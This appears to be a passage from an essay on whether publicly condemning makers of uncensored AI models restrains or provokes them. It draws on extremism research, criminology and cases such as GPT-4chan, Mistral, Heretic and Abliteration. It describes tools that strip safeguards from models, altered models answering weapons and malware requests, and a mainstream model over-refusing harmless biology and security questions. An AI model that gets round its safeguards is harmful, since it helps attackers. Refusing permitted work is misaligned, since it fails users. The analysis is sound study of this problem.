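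The nine messages combined three arguments with three speakers. The social argument described what ISIS had done to civilians, the political one accused its leaders of deceiving followers for power and money, and the religious one quoted the Quran. Participants read that the speaker was the US government, an imam or a defector from ISIS. Taken together, the messages slightly reduced support for the group. The political argument from a defector reduced support the most, by an average of about 0.8 points compared with the neutral text.

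The researchers had also asked participants how much they liked structure and disliked unpredictable situations, a preference psychologists call the need for closure. Earlier research links it to extremist views. People with a high need for closure responded worse to five of the nine messages, and the researchers concluded that these messages had increased their support for ISIS. The five were the religious argument in all three versions and the social argument when it came from an imam or a defector. None of the political messages backfired significantly.

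The finding is a warning that an average can hide a bad effect on the people who matter most, but it is not strong evidence. All five results depend on the same comparison group, the people who read the neutral text. In that group, people with a high need for closure supported ISIS somewhat less. If that was a fluke, it would have made every message look worse. Average support across the whole sample was 3.03 out of 7, which is surprisingly high and suggests that some participants answered carelessly. The researchers also did not check whether the changes lasted beyond the survey. This one experiment does not justify their advice that governments should stop using such messages.

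### Harm from many people and harm from a few

As in the earlier example of condemnation driving out 60 of 100 makers, a ban increases total harm only if the members who stay add more harm than the departures remove. When campaigners forced the hate forum offline, 13% of casual users stayed, so they would have had to become about 7.7 times (1 ÷ 0.13) as harmful to cancel the benefit. Half of the core users stayed, so they would have had to become only twice as harmful.

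Overall, then, a backfire is unlikely when many people each do a little of the harm, as with everyday abuse. No increase in hostility in these studies came close to 7.7 times. But when a few committed people do the harm, a much smaller change in their behaviour could outweigh the loss of thousands of casual followers.

Suppose a group has 10,000 casual followers and 40 committed members, and each committed member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. The expected number of attacks is 0.04 a year. A ban drives away most of the followers and 20 of the committed members, but it angers the other 20 so much that their chance triples. The expected number of attacks rises to 0.06 a year, even though almost every measure of the group's activity has fallen.

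The result could reverse later, because committed members usually start as newcomers. If the ban also stops recruitment, and a quarter of the committed members lose interest each year, about 11 will remain after two years. Even at the higher rate, the expected number of attacks would then be about 0.034, which is lower than before the ban. A ban could be dangerous at first and helpful later, and studies that last a few months and count posts would miss both effects.

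Condemning uncensored models is therefore more likely to backfire overall by provoking a single release that helps someone carry out a catastrophic attack than by increasing routine fraud, which involves many users. One angry developer could produce such a release, but only with a capable base model and some skill, which condemnation doesn't provide.

### Why AI developers are a different case

Most makers of uncensored models are hobbyists doing something lawful, and many reasonable people see nothing wrong with altering a model so that it will write a violent novel. The extremist groups in this research, by contrast, celebrated murder, abused children or harassed people for their race or weight, and people could condemn them without first arguing that they had done wrong. There is also no evidence that makers of uncensored models, as a group, admire each other for the harm their models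 do.

The studies of bans are relevant mainly because makers also rely on large platforms and can move elsewhere. In both settings, inconvenience is probably more likely to deter casual users than committed ones. But a hateful community loses much of its purpose when it loses its audience, while a downloaded model keeps working. The "saints" and 764 are much less relevant. They show that a group can reward terrible acts, but not that a forum of programmers is likely to.

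Treating hobbyists as extremists would be unfair and could create the hostility that critics fear. A hobbyist who might have listened to an argument about testing would learn that his critics see no difference between him and a terrorist. The word "accelerationist" has two unrelated meanings, which makes it easier to confuse the two groups.

A punishment that many people consider excessive can also attract supporters from outside the group. In 2025 Britain banned Palestine Action, a protest group known for direct action, as a terrorist organisation. *US sanctions Palestine Action and other 'far-left groups'* (Watkins, 2026) includes a photograph of police arresting an 89-year-old at a "Lift The Ban" demonstration in London that August. The ban meant that people who objected to it could defy the government by saying in public that they supported the group. A campaign that called ordinary model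 makers extremists could similarly gain them sympathisers, including people who had never wanted an uncensored model.

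## What happened after AI releases were condemned

This question is about people who make AI models, so their history should count for more than that of hackers or extremists. But only a few cases in which critics condemned a release are well documented. For each, it is useful to know who objected, how the maker's community reacted, what hosts and funders did, and whether the maker carried on. GPT-4chan has the fullest record because much of the argument took place on its download page.

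### How critics persuaded a host

Hugging Face at first decided to keep GPT-4chan online. Its head, Clément Delangue, explained why in KCramer's discussion thread, *Decision to Post*. He called the bots' posts on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate", but thought the model could help researchers study the forum and find weaknesses in existing tests of truthfulness. The company left the files available because Kilcher had warned people about the model's problems. It disabled only the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser.

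Oakden-Rayner, who had trained as a doctor, pointed out that medical researchers often have to register and describe their project before using sensitive data, and suggested a similar system for risky models. Other participants asked why anyone could still download GPT-4chan when the company was already building such a feature, called gating. Engineers hurried to finish it and switched it on for GPT-4chan on 7 June, four days after Kilcher published his video. Soon afterwards the company shut off access completely.

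This is the critics' clearest success among the AI cases, and they achieved it without changing Kilcher's mind. Condemnation might not have been necessary, though, because a host with access controls ready could have settled the matter privately. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and one of its employees later said the company should probably have asked him to wait for stronger controls, according to The Gradient.

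The restriction did provoke a few people who already wanted the model. When one user complained that they could no longer load it for research, another linked to a copy on the Internet Archive, and later said they had made the copy because the model "should be allowed". A third was glad to have it running "before the arbiters of morality pruned it".

Most of the downloads came too early for the wider argument to have caused them. One critic had already counted more than a thousand on 6 June, the day Oakden-Rayner posted the thread that spread the dispute across Twitter. That was roughly 70% of the total, which was a little over 1,400 when Hugging Face removed the model. Oakden-Rayner had posted a brief warning on 3 June, but it didn't link to the model.

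### What Kilcher and his audience made of it

Kilcher treated the criticism partly as a joke. He tweeted that AI ethics people were just angry that he had "Rick rolled" them, referring to an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley song. He also answered some of it seriously, asking Oakden-Rayner for a concrete example of harm that people could not have caused with existing models. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that Kilcher's ten bots wrote about a tenth of everything posted on the board over two 24-hour periods. Critics thought that was harm enough, since nobody on the board had agreed to take part in an experiment.

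Technical communities disagreed about him. Users of Hacker News and Reddit's machine learning forum generally responded well, while those on Hugging Face and LessWrong were mostly critical. One Hugging Face user wrote that the only warning the model needed was that it was "extremely based" and could cause "lib melt downs". "Based" is slang for admirably indifferent to what other people think, and "libs" are liberals. This user admired the model for upsetting political opponents, which is a clear example of the prestige effect. However, even the person who had copied the model to the Internet Archive to keep it available replied that making it political was unhelpful, and the admirer conceded the point.

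Oakden-Rayner, who had condemned Kilcher, received transphobic and other hateful messages after their exchange, and Kilcher condemned the messages. If critics expect such abuse, some will keep quiet next time, and a reckless release could go unchallenged even if a challenge would have worked.

Liang and Reich (2022), two Stanford professors, began circulating their statement two weeks after Hugging Face acted. They wrote that Kilcher's "actions deserve censure". Their objection was narrower than the earlier argument on Hugging Face. They accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on hateful text, for example to detect it, but condemned Kilcher for letting bots post it without saying they were bots. By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and senior managers at Apple, Meta and DeepMind. Andrey Kurenkov also signed, although he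 had written earlier that month that criticising a person who expected or wanted a controversy "does little good".

By then the statement could affect only Kilcher's reputation and later releases by him or others, and it does not seem to have isolated him. *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023) names him as a co-founder of Open Assistant, a free chatbot that came out in April 2023 after five months' work by 13,500 volunteers. Many of the volunteers may never have heard of the statement, and others may not have cared.

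Open Assistant was also a more conventional project. Its team built a safety system, found that it blocked legitimate questions, and began refining it. Some volunteers thought the chatbot should have no limits, and one argued that it should repeat a racial slur a thousand times if a user asked. Kilcher told Thompson that some people would misuse the chatbot but that "the pros outweigh the cons". He may have moved on to more respectable work because of the censure, but ChatGPT had also come out in the meantime, and a free alternative was an obvious project for an AI researcher.

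### A model copied without an outcry

Copies of GPT-4chan appeared when Hugging Face restricted it, but people also copied WizardLM 2, which nobody had campaigned against. The copies are therefore weak evidence that the criticism of GPT-4chan backfired.

A Microsoft research team based in China published WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and described it as one of the most powerful open models. The team deleted it a few hours later, saying it had "accidentally missed" a safety test. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to check whether a model will carry out harmful tasks before release, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. By then, several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

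WizardLM 2 is an imperfect comparison for GPT-4chan because it was useful, which gave people a practical reason to keep it, and because its deletion could have caused some reactance even though nobody was blaming anyone. Still, the copies of GPT-4chan don't show that condemnation caused more copying than an apologetic withdrawal would have, since some users will save any model they expect to disappear.

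### Hartford and the people who defended him

In May 2023, Eric Hartford published WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, which was based on the first WizardLM. On 8 May a user, Delcos, posted *You're doing gods work son* on the model's page and told Hartford that he was "maybe even the best". The message doesn't mention any critics, and the thread doesn't show whether Delcos admired Hartford's skill, his generosity or his willingness to offend.

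The dispute became personal when Reddit users who run models on their own computers heard that someone on Hugging Face was trying to get Hartford fired from Microsoft and his model taken down. They urged one another to support him. But according to Thompson, Microsoft had laid Hartford off in 2022, before he started work on the model. If so, a complaint to the company might still have been malicious, but it could not have gotten him fired.

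The rally is still some of the best evidence that an attack can win a maker support. In the two-audience model, insiders might admire a condemned colleague because he has given something up. Hartford had given up nothing at Microsoft, yet people rallied to him, presumably because they believed his livelihood was at risk. But they were also defending him against what they saw as harassment, and many people would do that for a colleague whose work they thought was ordinary. An open letter that criticised the model without targeting his job might not have produced the same response.

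Another user seemed eager for condemnation. *I am like so super outraged*, a parody posted after Hartford released a larger version, claims that the model has reduced the writer's whole family to tears, including a baby whose first words lament it. The post ends by asking the news outlets Vice or The Verge to include the writer in a screenshot if they publish an "outrage article". The writer would evidently have considered appearing in one an honour, or at least a good joke. But the writer was a fan, and mocking a critic takes much less work than making a model.

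Public critics were less certain than they had been about GPT-4chan. Oren Etzioni, who had run the Allen Institute for AI and had signed the statement against Kilcher, told Thompson that concern about uncensored chatbots was "completely legitimate", but asked what solution would suit "a society that prizes free speech". Hartford was confident that criticism would achieve nothing. He compared uncensored models to the printing press and the car, and said people might have delayed such inventions by "another decade or two" but could not have stopped them, though many of his critics would have welcomed a ten-year delay to uncensored models.

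### The Andreessen Horowitz grant

Hartford soon had a powerful supporter in the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) announced on 30 August that the firm would give grants to people who improved open models. Their examples of valuable work included "removing censorship from LLM outputs" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots) and getting models to run on low-powered machines.

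The firm did not say how much it was giving. Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had no control over Dolphin, the project it funded. The only condition was that the firm could decide whether he should thank it when the model came out. The firm also planned a dinner where the recipients could meet and perhaps think of ideas for companies.

Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI, saw the programme as part of a "culture war" between people who want central control of AI and people who think it is safer to spread it widely. He expected the grants to help the firm present itself as on the side of the "little guy". If he is right, a funder can gain standing by backing someone whom others condemn. However, Clark's own company is on the opposite side of that argument from the firm. The firm's condition also fits his theory only loosely, because it let the firm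 choose not to be thanked publicly, and a funder that wanted credit for defying critics would have insisted on public thanks.

The grant shows that condemnation did not deter every funder, but not that it attracted this one. Dolphin was an open version of a Microsoft research model called Orca, and the investment firm was also funding other open projects, including a program for running models at home. An investor who wanted more competition with OpenAI had enough reason to fund both.

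Hartford remained prominent, and his Hugging Face page later had 2,469 followers. Some of them would have followed him even if nobody had complained, because he had written a how-to essay and his models were easy to install.

### Mistral's first model

In September 2023 the French company Mistral released its first model by tweeting a link with no explanation. The link led to a torrent, a file that people download from one another's computers instead of from a central site. This meant that critics who objected later could not get the model taken down by asking a host to delete it.

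Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, posted the answers Mistral's model gave to 178 questions, many of them harmful. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reports that his main complaint was that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all. He said that if the company meant to release a model without moderation, it should have been open about that from the start. The article also reports that Mistral later added a note to its website, and a similar one to Hugging Face, saying that the model had no moderation mechanism and that the company looked forward to working with the community on guardrails.

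Mistral never explained the timing and may have planned to add the notes anyway, but the notes supplied much of what Röttger had asked for. His criticism was specific, and the company could satisfy it by adding a sentence, without withdrawing anything. It could not have met a demand to delete the model.

Many accelerationists, meanwhile, were calling the release "based". They had several reasons to like it, since the model was free, capable for its size and easy to modify, and Mistral said it was fighting "censorship and bias". Defiance was probably part of the attraction too, because Mistral had ignored the usual safety announcements. But 404 Media doesn't separate praise from before and after Röttger's list, so the list may not have added to the praise.

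In December 2023 Andreessen Horowitz led an investment that valued Mistral at about $2 billion, up from $260 million when the model came out. Investors had a good commercial reason to want a share of a European company that could train competitive models, so not much of the increase should be credited to its reputation for defiance. Still, condemnation by safety researchers was no great obstacle to raising money in 2023.

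### A movement with named opponents

The accelerationists who praised Mistral had organised the year before, in 2022, when several pseudonymous Twitter users began promoting effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. The best-known founder of e/acc called himself Beff Jezos, after Jeff Bezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

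From the start, supporters of e/acc defined themselves partly by whom they disagreed with. They called people who wanted to slow AI down "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers". The prestige effect seems likely to be strong in a group like this because, to its members, an attack from a "decel" confirms that the target is on the right side. But the movement began months before ChatGPT appeared and before many people were attacking makers of uncensored models, so the condemnation of releases did not create it.

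Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, gave these ideas a more respectable platform in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Under the heading "The Enemy", he lists ideas such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", and says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He also argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls those deaths "a form of murder".

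Andreessen's condemnation of safety advocates is at least as severe as anything in the statement against Kilcher. He and Geoffrey Miller, who wants to stigmatise people who build AI, both hope that the other side's work will come to seem immoral. If being condemned by opponents always raised people's standing, Andreessen should have made safety advocates more popular among themselves, and perhaps he did. People who expect a backlash from accelerationists seldom ask whether safety advocates react the same way when accelerationists condemn them.

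The movement has had mixed political success. Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 by revoking the previous administration's main order on AI safety. But Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that in August 2026 his administration introduced a scheme in which the largest American developers voluntarily submit new models to the government for a safety check before release. Although the administration still puts beating China first, it had accepted that some models need checking, which is a retreat from the e/acc position. The scheme exempts all open-source models, so the accelerationists had lost very little on the releases at issue here.

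### Reporters and lawmakers discover Heretic

In May 2026 Heretic, a tool that removes safeguards from AI models, attracted more mainstream attention than any uncensored model had. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, published a joint investigation on 25 May in which a reporter used the tool on a model from Meta. According to a summary of the findings that the law firm Akerman sent to its clients, the altered models answered requests about weapons and malicious software that the originals had refused.

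A newspaper investigation into Heretic did not lead GitHub, Google or Meta to change their existing rules, which already permitted the tool. GitHub, which hosts Heretic, said it allows code that could be misused if the code has educational value and "provides a net benefit to the security community". Google called the removal of safeguards a known problem for all open models. Meta declined to comment, but pointed to its policy of not releasing models that pose a catastrophic risk unless it has reduced that risk.

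Weidmann, Heretic's developer, used the attention to describe his success. He told the Financial Times that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's newest model within 90 minutes of its release. A programmer could admire that speed without caring whom it upset, and the investigation gave him a large audience for the claim.

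Criticism from Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican congressman who had called the April demonstration frightening, was less precise. He said that such software was available on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people get it from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. A programmer who uses both sites every day would probably conclude from the remark that Ogles didn't understand the subject, which makes his warning easier to dismiss.

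The available counts of altered models can't show whether the publicity led to more releases. Alice found that Heretic had been gaining popularity on GitHub since February, so any growth after May could have been part of that trend.

In early October, Hugging Face removed the version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker reports, its maker's account still offered several models described as unrestricted, including one updated in the previous few days. Another of the account's altered versions of GLM-5.3, whose name didn't mention cyberattacks, remained available to anyone who accepted certain conditions. If Hugging Face removed the first version because of its name, the removal taught makers to be careful about how they advertise their models, which is a much smaller gain than getting them to be careful about what they release.

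Hugging Face may come under more pressure, because the chip company Nvidia has bought it. A large public company has more investors and business customers who could object. But Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has publicly defended open weights and may not want to appear to restrict them.

Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how abliteration works, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether altered models should be available. His doubts matter because the people who make these models can't easily dismiss him as an outsider who doesn't understand their work.

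### A company that sells what others refuse

Most makers of uncensored models give them away, but Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, named after the technique, rents out access to altered models over the internet. On 31 August 2026 it launched one based on GLM-5.3. According to Wright, it appeals to developers who are tired of models that refuse too much. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, many customers complained that it rejected harmless questions about biology and computer security.

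Critics responded within days. Ejaaz Ahamadeen, an investor who hosts an AI podcast, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in altered versions of other companies' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found it alarming that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". He was criticizing policymakers, since no federal rule required the company to keep any safeguards. Wright called the approach reckless. Late in September, Anthropic published its report on how easily people could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

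Abliteration responded by releasing another, cheaper model on 23 October, while website owners around the world were rushing to fix newly disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The headline of Wright's second article, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (2026), also describes this as "the worst possible time".

The timing of Abliteration's launches suggests that the company was responding to new open models, though the sequence could also be read as defiance. Its October product was an altered version of a DeepSeek model whose name ends in 1017, which probably stands for 17 October. If so, Abliteration launched its version six days after the original became available. Its August launch came in the same month as the release of GLM-5.3. The company seems to bring out a product whenever a good open model appears, and it would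 probably have done so in October even without the criticism.

The company also does not present itself mainly as a rebel. It has provocatively advertised AI that "doesn't say no", but on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, it addresses security testers, researchers and defence contractors, and promises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't". It offers customers audits and a way to set their own rules. A spokesperson told Wright that its models would not produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. In October the company recommended the cheaper model to "defenders".

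Carvalho and Koyama's theory of religious groups suggested a similar prediction for accelerationists: a group that depends on people with money will play down its strangeness. A business customer's managers and lawyers would have to approve the purchase, and notoriety would make that harder. Abliteration may have adopted some of its limits to reassure them, in which case disapproval has restrained it a little. Without sales figures from before and after the criticism, nobody can tell whether the criticism drove customers away or attracted new ones.

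Renting out a model also makes a company more dependent on other firms than giving one away does. Abliteration has to pay for powerful chips and collect money from customers, so a cloud provider or payment firm could shut it down, at least for a while. McGuire noted that American technology makes such services possible, so American critics could put pressure on some of those suppliers.

### Defiance after the leading companies turn cautious

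When e/acc began, the leading AI companies were speeding up. Someone who mocked safety advocates in 2023 could feel that the people doing the most impressive work were on his side. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. According to Wright, OpenAI and Anthropic were by then slowing some of their internal research after a series of well-publicised security incidents involving their own systems.

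Condemnation from the heads of the richest AI companies could make defiance more attractive. Academics had little power over the maker who ignored them in 2022, but a maker who ignores these executives can present himself as an underdog. He can also point out that their companies sell closed models and would benefit if open ones became scarce. Weidmann can cite each joint appeal from those companies as another example of the concentrated power he complains about.

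Condemnation could also make defiance less attractive, because accelerationists admire people who build powerful systems. When such people ask for a slower pace, "decel" stops being an insult for timid outsiders who don't understand the technology. Someone who wants a career at a leading company now has to consider that its head may disapprove of a reckless release. The rush to fix PHP in October has also made the danger easier to imagine. Businesses and governments took their websites offline, and many programmers must have spent that week repairing theirs.

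The two effects probably fall on different people. Makers of uncensored models mostly complain about who controls AI, and caution from a few large companies supports that complaint. Accelerationists complain about delay, and they have lost allies whose success used to help their case. If that is right, condemnation by the heads of leading companies would be more likely to embarrass accelerationists than makers of uncensored models. Those makers might respond better to criticism from academics or independent programmers, who have no product to protect. Testing this would require repeated surveys of both communities.

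Every harmless request that a mainstream model refuses is a possible sale for a company like Abliteration. That would be true even if its customers thought safety advocates were entirely right about the danger.

### The cases compared

| Case | How insiders reacted | What gatekeepers did | Effect with some support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Fans approved, technical forums disagreed | Hugging Face gated it, then shut off access | Restraint through a host, with some prestige | Whether fans admired the prank or the offence it gave |
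| WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, 2023 | Users praised the maker and rallied to him | Andreessen Horowitz funded his later work | Prestige, at least partly from sympathy | Whether the dispute influenced the grant |
| Mistral 7B, 2023 | Accelerationists called it "based" | Nobody could delete the torrent | Prestige, along with a small concession to a critic | Whether criticism added to the praise |
| WizardLM 2, 2024 | Users copied it | Microsoft withdrew it under its own rules | None, since nobody had condemned it | How much more copying an outcry would have caused |
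| Heretic, 2026 | Use was already growing | GitHub kept it | Publicity for the developer's skill | Whether coverage changed the number of altered models |
| Abliteration, 2026 | Little public reaction | None reported to have acted | Demand | Whether criticism won or lost it customers |

The table contains almost no evidence for the provocation effect in its strict sense. The best example is the user who copied GPT-4chan because they thought it should be allowed, but that user was reacting to a restriction. None of the makers is known to have released a model because critics told him not to. The cases offer more support for the prestige effect, mostly from 2023, but admiration for skill, openness or free speech could explain much of what people said. Net backfire cannot be assessed because nobody counted the models that other developers published or abandoned after each dispute.

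Six of the makers whom critics singled out kept working on AI models or tools afterwards: Kilcher, Hartford, Mistral, Weidmann, Abliteration and the maker of the cyberattack model. Six cases are too few to show that condemnation rarely stops people. If 39% of all makers gave up when critics condemned them, the chance that six picked at random would all carry on is 0.61<sup>6</sup>, or about 5%. So even a random sample of six in which nobody gave up could not rule out that condemnation stops more than a third of the people it is aimed at.

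This sample is also far from random. Imagine that critics condemn 100 makers, 70 quietly give up, and reporters later write about ten of the 30 who are still publishing. All ten articles would describe someone who carried on, even though condemnation had stopped most of the makers. Critics also tend to choose targets who already have a supportive audience and a good chance of finding another funder. A student with forty followers might react very differently to a letter signed by 360 researchers.

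## Does it matter who condemns and how?

That student might also take criticism better from a former teacher than from 360 strangers. If people's reactions depend on who criticises them and how, each of the three views could be right about some developers. Condemnation would restrain those who value the critic's respect, provoke those who resent the critic, and make no difference to those who only want a model that answers. Criminologists have spent decades studying a similar question, why the same punishment seems to reform some offenders and make others worse.

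### Shaming that leaves a way back

The criminologist John Braithwaite thinks the difference lies in how people shame an offender. *Shame and Modernity* (Braithwaite, 1993) defines reintegrative shaming as disapproval from people who still respect the offender. They condemn what he did, but later they give him a chance to apologise, and they forgive him and show that he belongs again. Stigmatisation makes him an outcast, and "criminal" becomes the main fact about him, whatever else he does.

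Braithwaite expects stigmatisation to increase crime by making criminal subcultures more attractive to people everyone else has rejected. This resembles Becker's account of labelling, but Braithwaite still wants people to disapprove of crime. He writes in *Shame and Pride Management* that a society that doesn't treat rape as shameful will have a lot of it. He also wants businesses to find pollution shameful without being driven into subcultures that resist regulation, and critics of reckless AI releases want something similar.

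The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people feel shame mainly in front of those they depend on. His example was an eighteenth-century French marquise who bathed in front of a manservant without embarrassment. Another scholar doubted that such behavior was normal even then. But if Elias was right about dependence, a model maker who needs nothing from safety researchers could feel no shame at their open letter and still be embarrassed when another maker calls his work careless.

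A critic can also stigmatise someone while offering them a way back. Research on meetings designed to reintegrate offenders found that offenders experienced them as reintegrative but felt no less stigmatised than in court. Adding a few respectful words to a denunciation may therefore do little to reduce the stigma.

### When punishment produces defiance

Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, built on Braithwaite's work to explain why punishment has such different effects. Sherman, an American criminologist, expected a person to respond with defiant pride, and to offend more, under four conditions:

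- He thinks the punishment is unfair.
- He has weak ties to whoever is punishing him, or to the community they represent.
- He feels that the punishment brands him as a person.
- He refuses to acknowledge the shame it caused.

Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, set out what Sherman expected to follow a punishment that seems unfair:

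| Ties to the punisher | Person accepts the shame | Person refuses the shame |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Offends less | No effect |
| Weak | No effect, or offends less | Offends more |

Sherman also pointed out that a punishment can make the wider community more obedient but the person punished less so. In the AI case, that would mean condemnation makes the condemned developer more defiant without increasing defiance overall.

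Bouffard and Piquero tested the theory on 212 men who were born in 1945, grew up in Philadelphia and had at least one contact with the police. They counted a man as having weak ties if he had dropped out of high school, and as refusing shame if he said that after his first encounter he had feared nothing, including the reactions of family or employers. Among men who thought the police had treated them fairly, 52% had further contact with the police. Among those who thought the treatment unfair or stigmatising, the figure was 61% for high-school graduates, 79% for dropouts who accepted the shame and 67% for dropouts who refused it.

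Sherman would have expected the last group to reoffend the most. But it had only 12 men, and two more reoffenders would have raised its figure to 83%. The results support the combination of unfairness and weak ties better than they support the refusal of shame. This conclusion is uncertain, because the men described their first encounter years later, and those with long police records may have remembered it more bitterly.

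### An anonymous maker and an employed researcher

Suppose safety researchers publish a letter calling two people dangerous for releasing uncensored models. One uses a pseudonym and knows the critics only as names on the letter. He thinks the letter is unfair because the licence allowed him to alter the model and the critics have said nothing about companies that publish more capable ones. "Dangerous" describes him rather than his release, and admitting embarrassment would lower his standing on the forum. He therefore meets all four of Sherman's conditions for defiance. But he might just ignore the letter, since he has some protection in being able to escape the label by abandoning his pseudonym.

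The other works in a university laboratory. Her former supervisor signed the letter, as did people who may review her next paper. She may think the letter equally unfair, but she has strong ties to the critics, so Sherman would expect her to stop or to carry on as before. If the university then dismisses her, she loses the ties that restrained her.

Critics can't quickly build ties with an anonymous maker, but they can treat him more fairly. They could test his model before describing it, send him the results, tell him what would satisfy them, and criticise companies that do the same thing. Sherman thought that making punishment fairer would reduce crime more than making it harsher. However, he was writing about criminal punishment. A maker can avoid public criticism by closing a web page, so it probably does less either to deter him or to provoke defiance.

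### The Canberra trials

Between 1995 and 2000, researchers tested these ideas in the Reintegrative Shaming Experiments (RISE). They randomly assigned offenders caught by the Canberra police to either court or a conference. At a conference, a police officer brought together the offender, the victim, if there was one, and supporters of both. They spent an hour or two discussing the harm and agreeing how the offender would make up for it.

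The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Reintegrative shaming of violence, drink-driving and property crime* reports a large benefit in only one of the four trials, and CrimeSolutions' *Canberra Reintegrative Shaming Experiments* gives the number of people in each.

| Offence | Offenders | Conferences compared with court |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, under 30 | 110 | 38 fewer offences a year per 100 offenders |
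| Drink-driving, any age | 900 | About 4 more offences a year per 100 offenders |
| Property crime, under 18 | 238 | No significant difference |
| Shoplifting, under 18 | 135 | No significant difference |

Feeling fairly treated was evidently not enough to reduce offending. *Experiments in Restorative Policing* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) found that both offenders and victims thought conferences fairer than court, yet conferences reduced offending in only one trial. In the property trial, only 67% of the young people assigned to a conference had one, which could have hidden a benefit. But about 90% of the drink-drivers assigned to a conference had one, so missed conferences can't explain the drink-driving result.

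Tyler, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism*, followed the drink-drivers for four years and found no significant difference in reoffending between the two groups, although the increase among those sent to conferences had been statistically significant after one year. Drivers who felt fairly treated and reintegratively shamed reoffended less, whether they had gone to court or to a conference. This link may not be causal, because the researchers randomly assigned only the procedure, and drivers who already respected the law may have judged either procedure more kindly.

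Of the four offences, drink-driving is the most like publishing an uncensored model. It puts strangers at risk, and there is usually no victim who can describe the harm. Courts normally suspended a drink-driver's licence, but the police dropped the charges against drivers who attended a conference, so those drivers could presumably keep driving. If that explains the early increase, a conference was a poor substitute for a suspended licence. The AI equivalent would be talking sympathetically with a model's maker while the host leaves the model online.

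### Friends and rivals

Governments often receive similar criticism from friendly and hostile countries, so comparing their responses can show whether it matters who criticizes. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in Public Seminar that a government takes an ally's criticism more seriously because it values the alliance and has less reason to suspect hostile motives. It loses little by rejecting a rival's criticism, and its leaders may become more popular by doing so.

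Her main example is a 2009 Ugandan bill, some versions of which would have punished homosexuality with death. Western governments condemned it, and some suspended aid. In her account, Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of independence, and politicians championed it to win support. She compares this to a Trump supporter who boasts to his friends that a restaurant threw him out for wearing a campaign hat. Both are examples of the prestige effect, but one country's history can't show what its politicians would have done without the foreign outcry.

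Allies seldom criticise each other, because they have a relationship to lose. Rivals criticise each other freely, sometimes to please supporters at home or to damage the other country. Terman concludes that shaming is most common where it is least likely to work. In *When does shaming work*, a UChicago News interview about her 2023 book, she adds that foreign shaming makes the public in the targeted country more nationalistic and more hostile to human rights campaigners.

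Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The relational politics of shame*, measured how much a government's response to criticism depends on its relationship with the critic. They analysed about 41,000 recommendations from a United Nations process in which governments comment on each other's human rights records. They judged how close two governments were by how similarly those governments voted at the UN. A government was six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation for each standard deviation of extra closeness to the government making it, after allowing for the recommendation's subject and how much it demanded. Among the most demanding recommendations, the difference was eight points.

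Friendly critics had an advantage, but the size of the demand made a bigger difference. Other things being equal, governments were 28 points less likely to accept a call for a definite change than praise or a very mild suggestion. Accepting a recommendation is only a diplomatic promise, and Terman and Voeten did not measure whether governments kept it. Friendly governments may also have stayed silent when they expected a refusal, which would make them look more persuasive than they are.

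By this reasoning, Anthropic is badly placed to persuade people who publish open-weight models, because it sells closed ones. They would find it harder to dismiss criticism from another open-weight developer, or from Andrew Arditi, the abliteration researcher who has his own doubts about altered models.

### How Connor Leahy changed his mind

Leahy's GPT-2 replica is the best-known AI case in which a developer held back after friendly persuasion. Leahy wrote that he tended to assume the worst and had thought OpenAI might ignore or antagonise him. Instead, people from OpenAI and then MIRI reasoned with him. Nobody had punished or stigmatised him, so Sherman's theory would not have predicted defiance.

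LessWrong readers disagreed about how much the courtesy mattered. One thought Leahy would have published the model out of spite if the same argument had come from 4chan with insults. Another replied that Leahy had seriously answered many online comments, including some that were mostly sneering, and would probably have listened anyway.

The reader who imagined the insults also suspected that Leahy was protecting his reputation. The replica was weaker than even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published, so withholding it prevented little or no harm. Leahy had written a long essay about why his replica mattered, and then had to admit that it hadn't worked. Announcing that he would withhold it on principle was a more dignified way to end the project.

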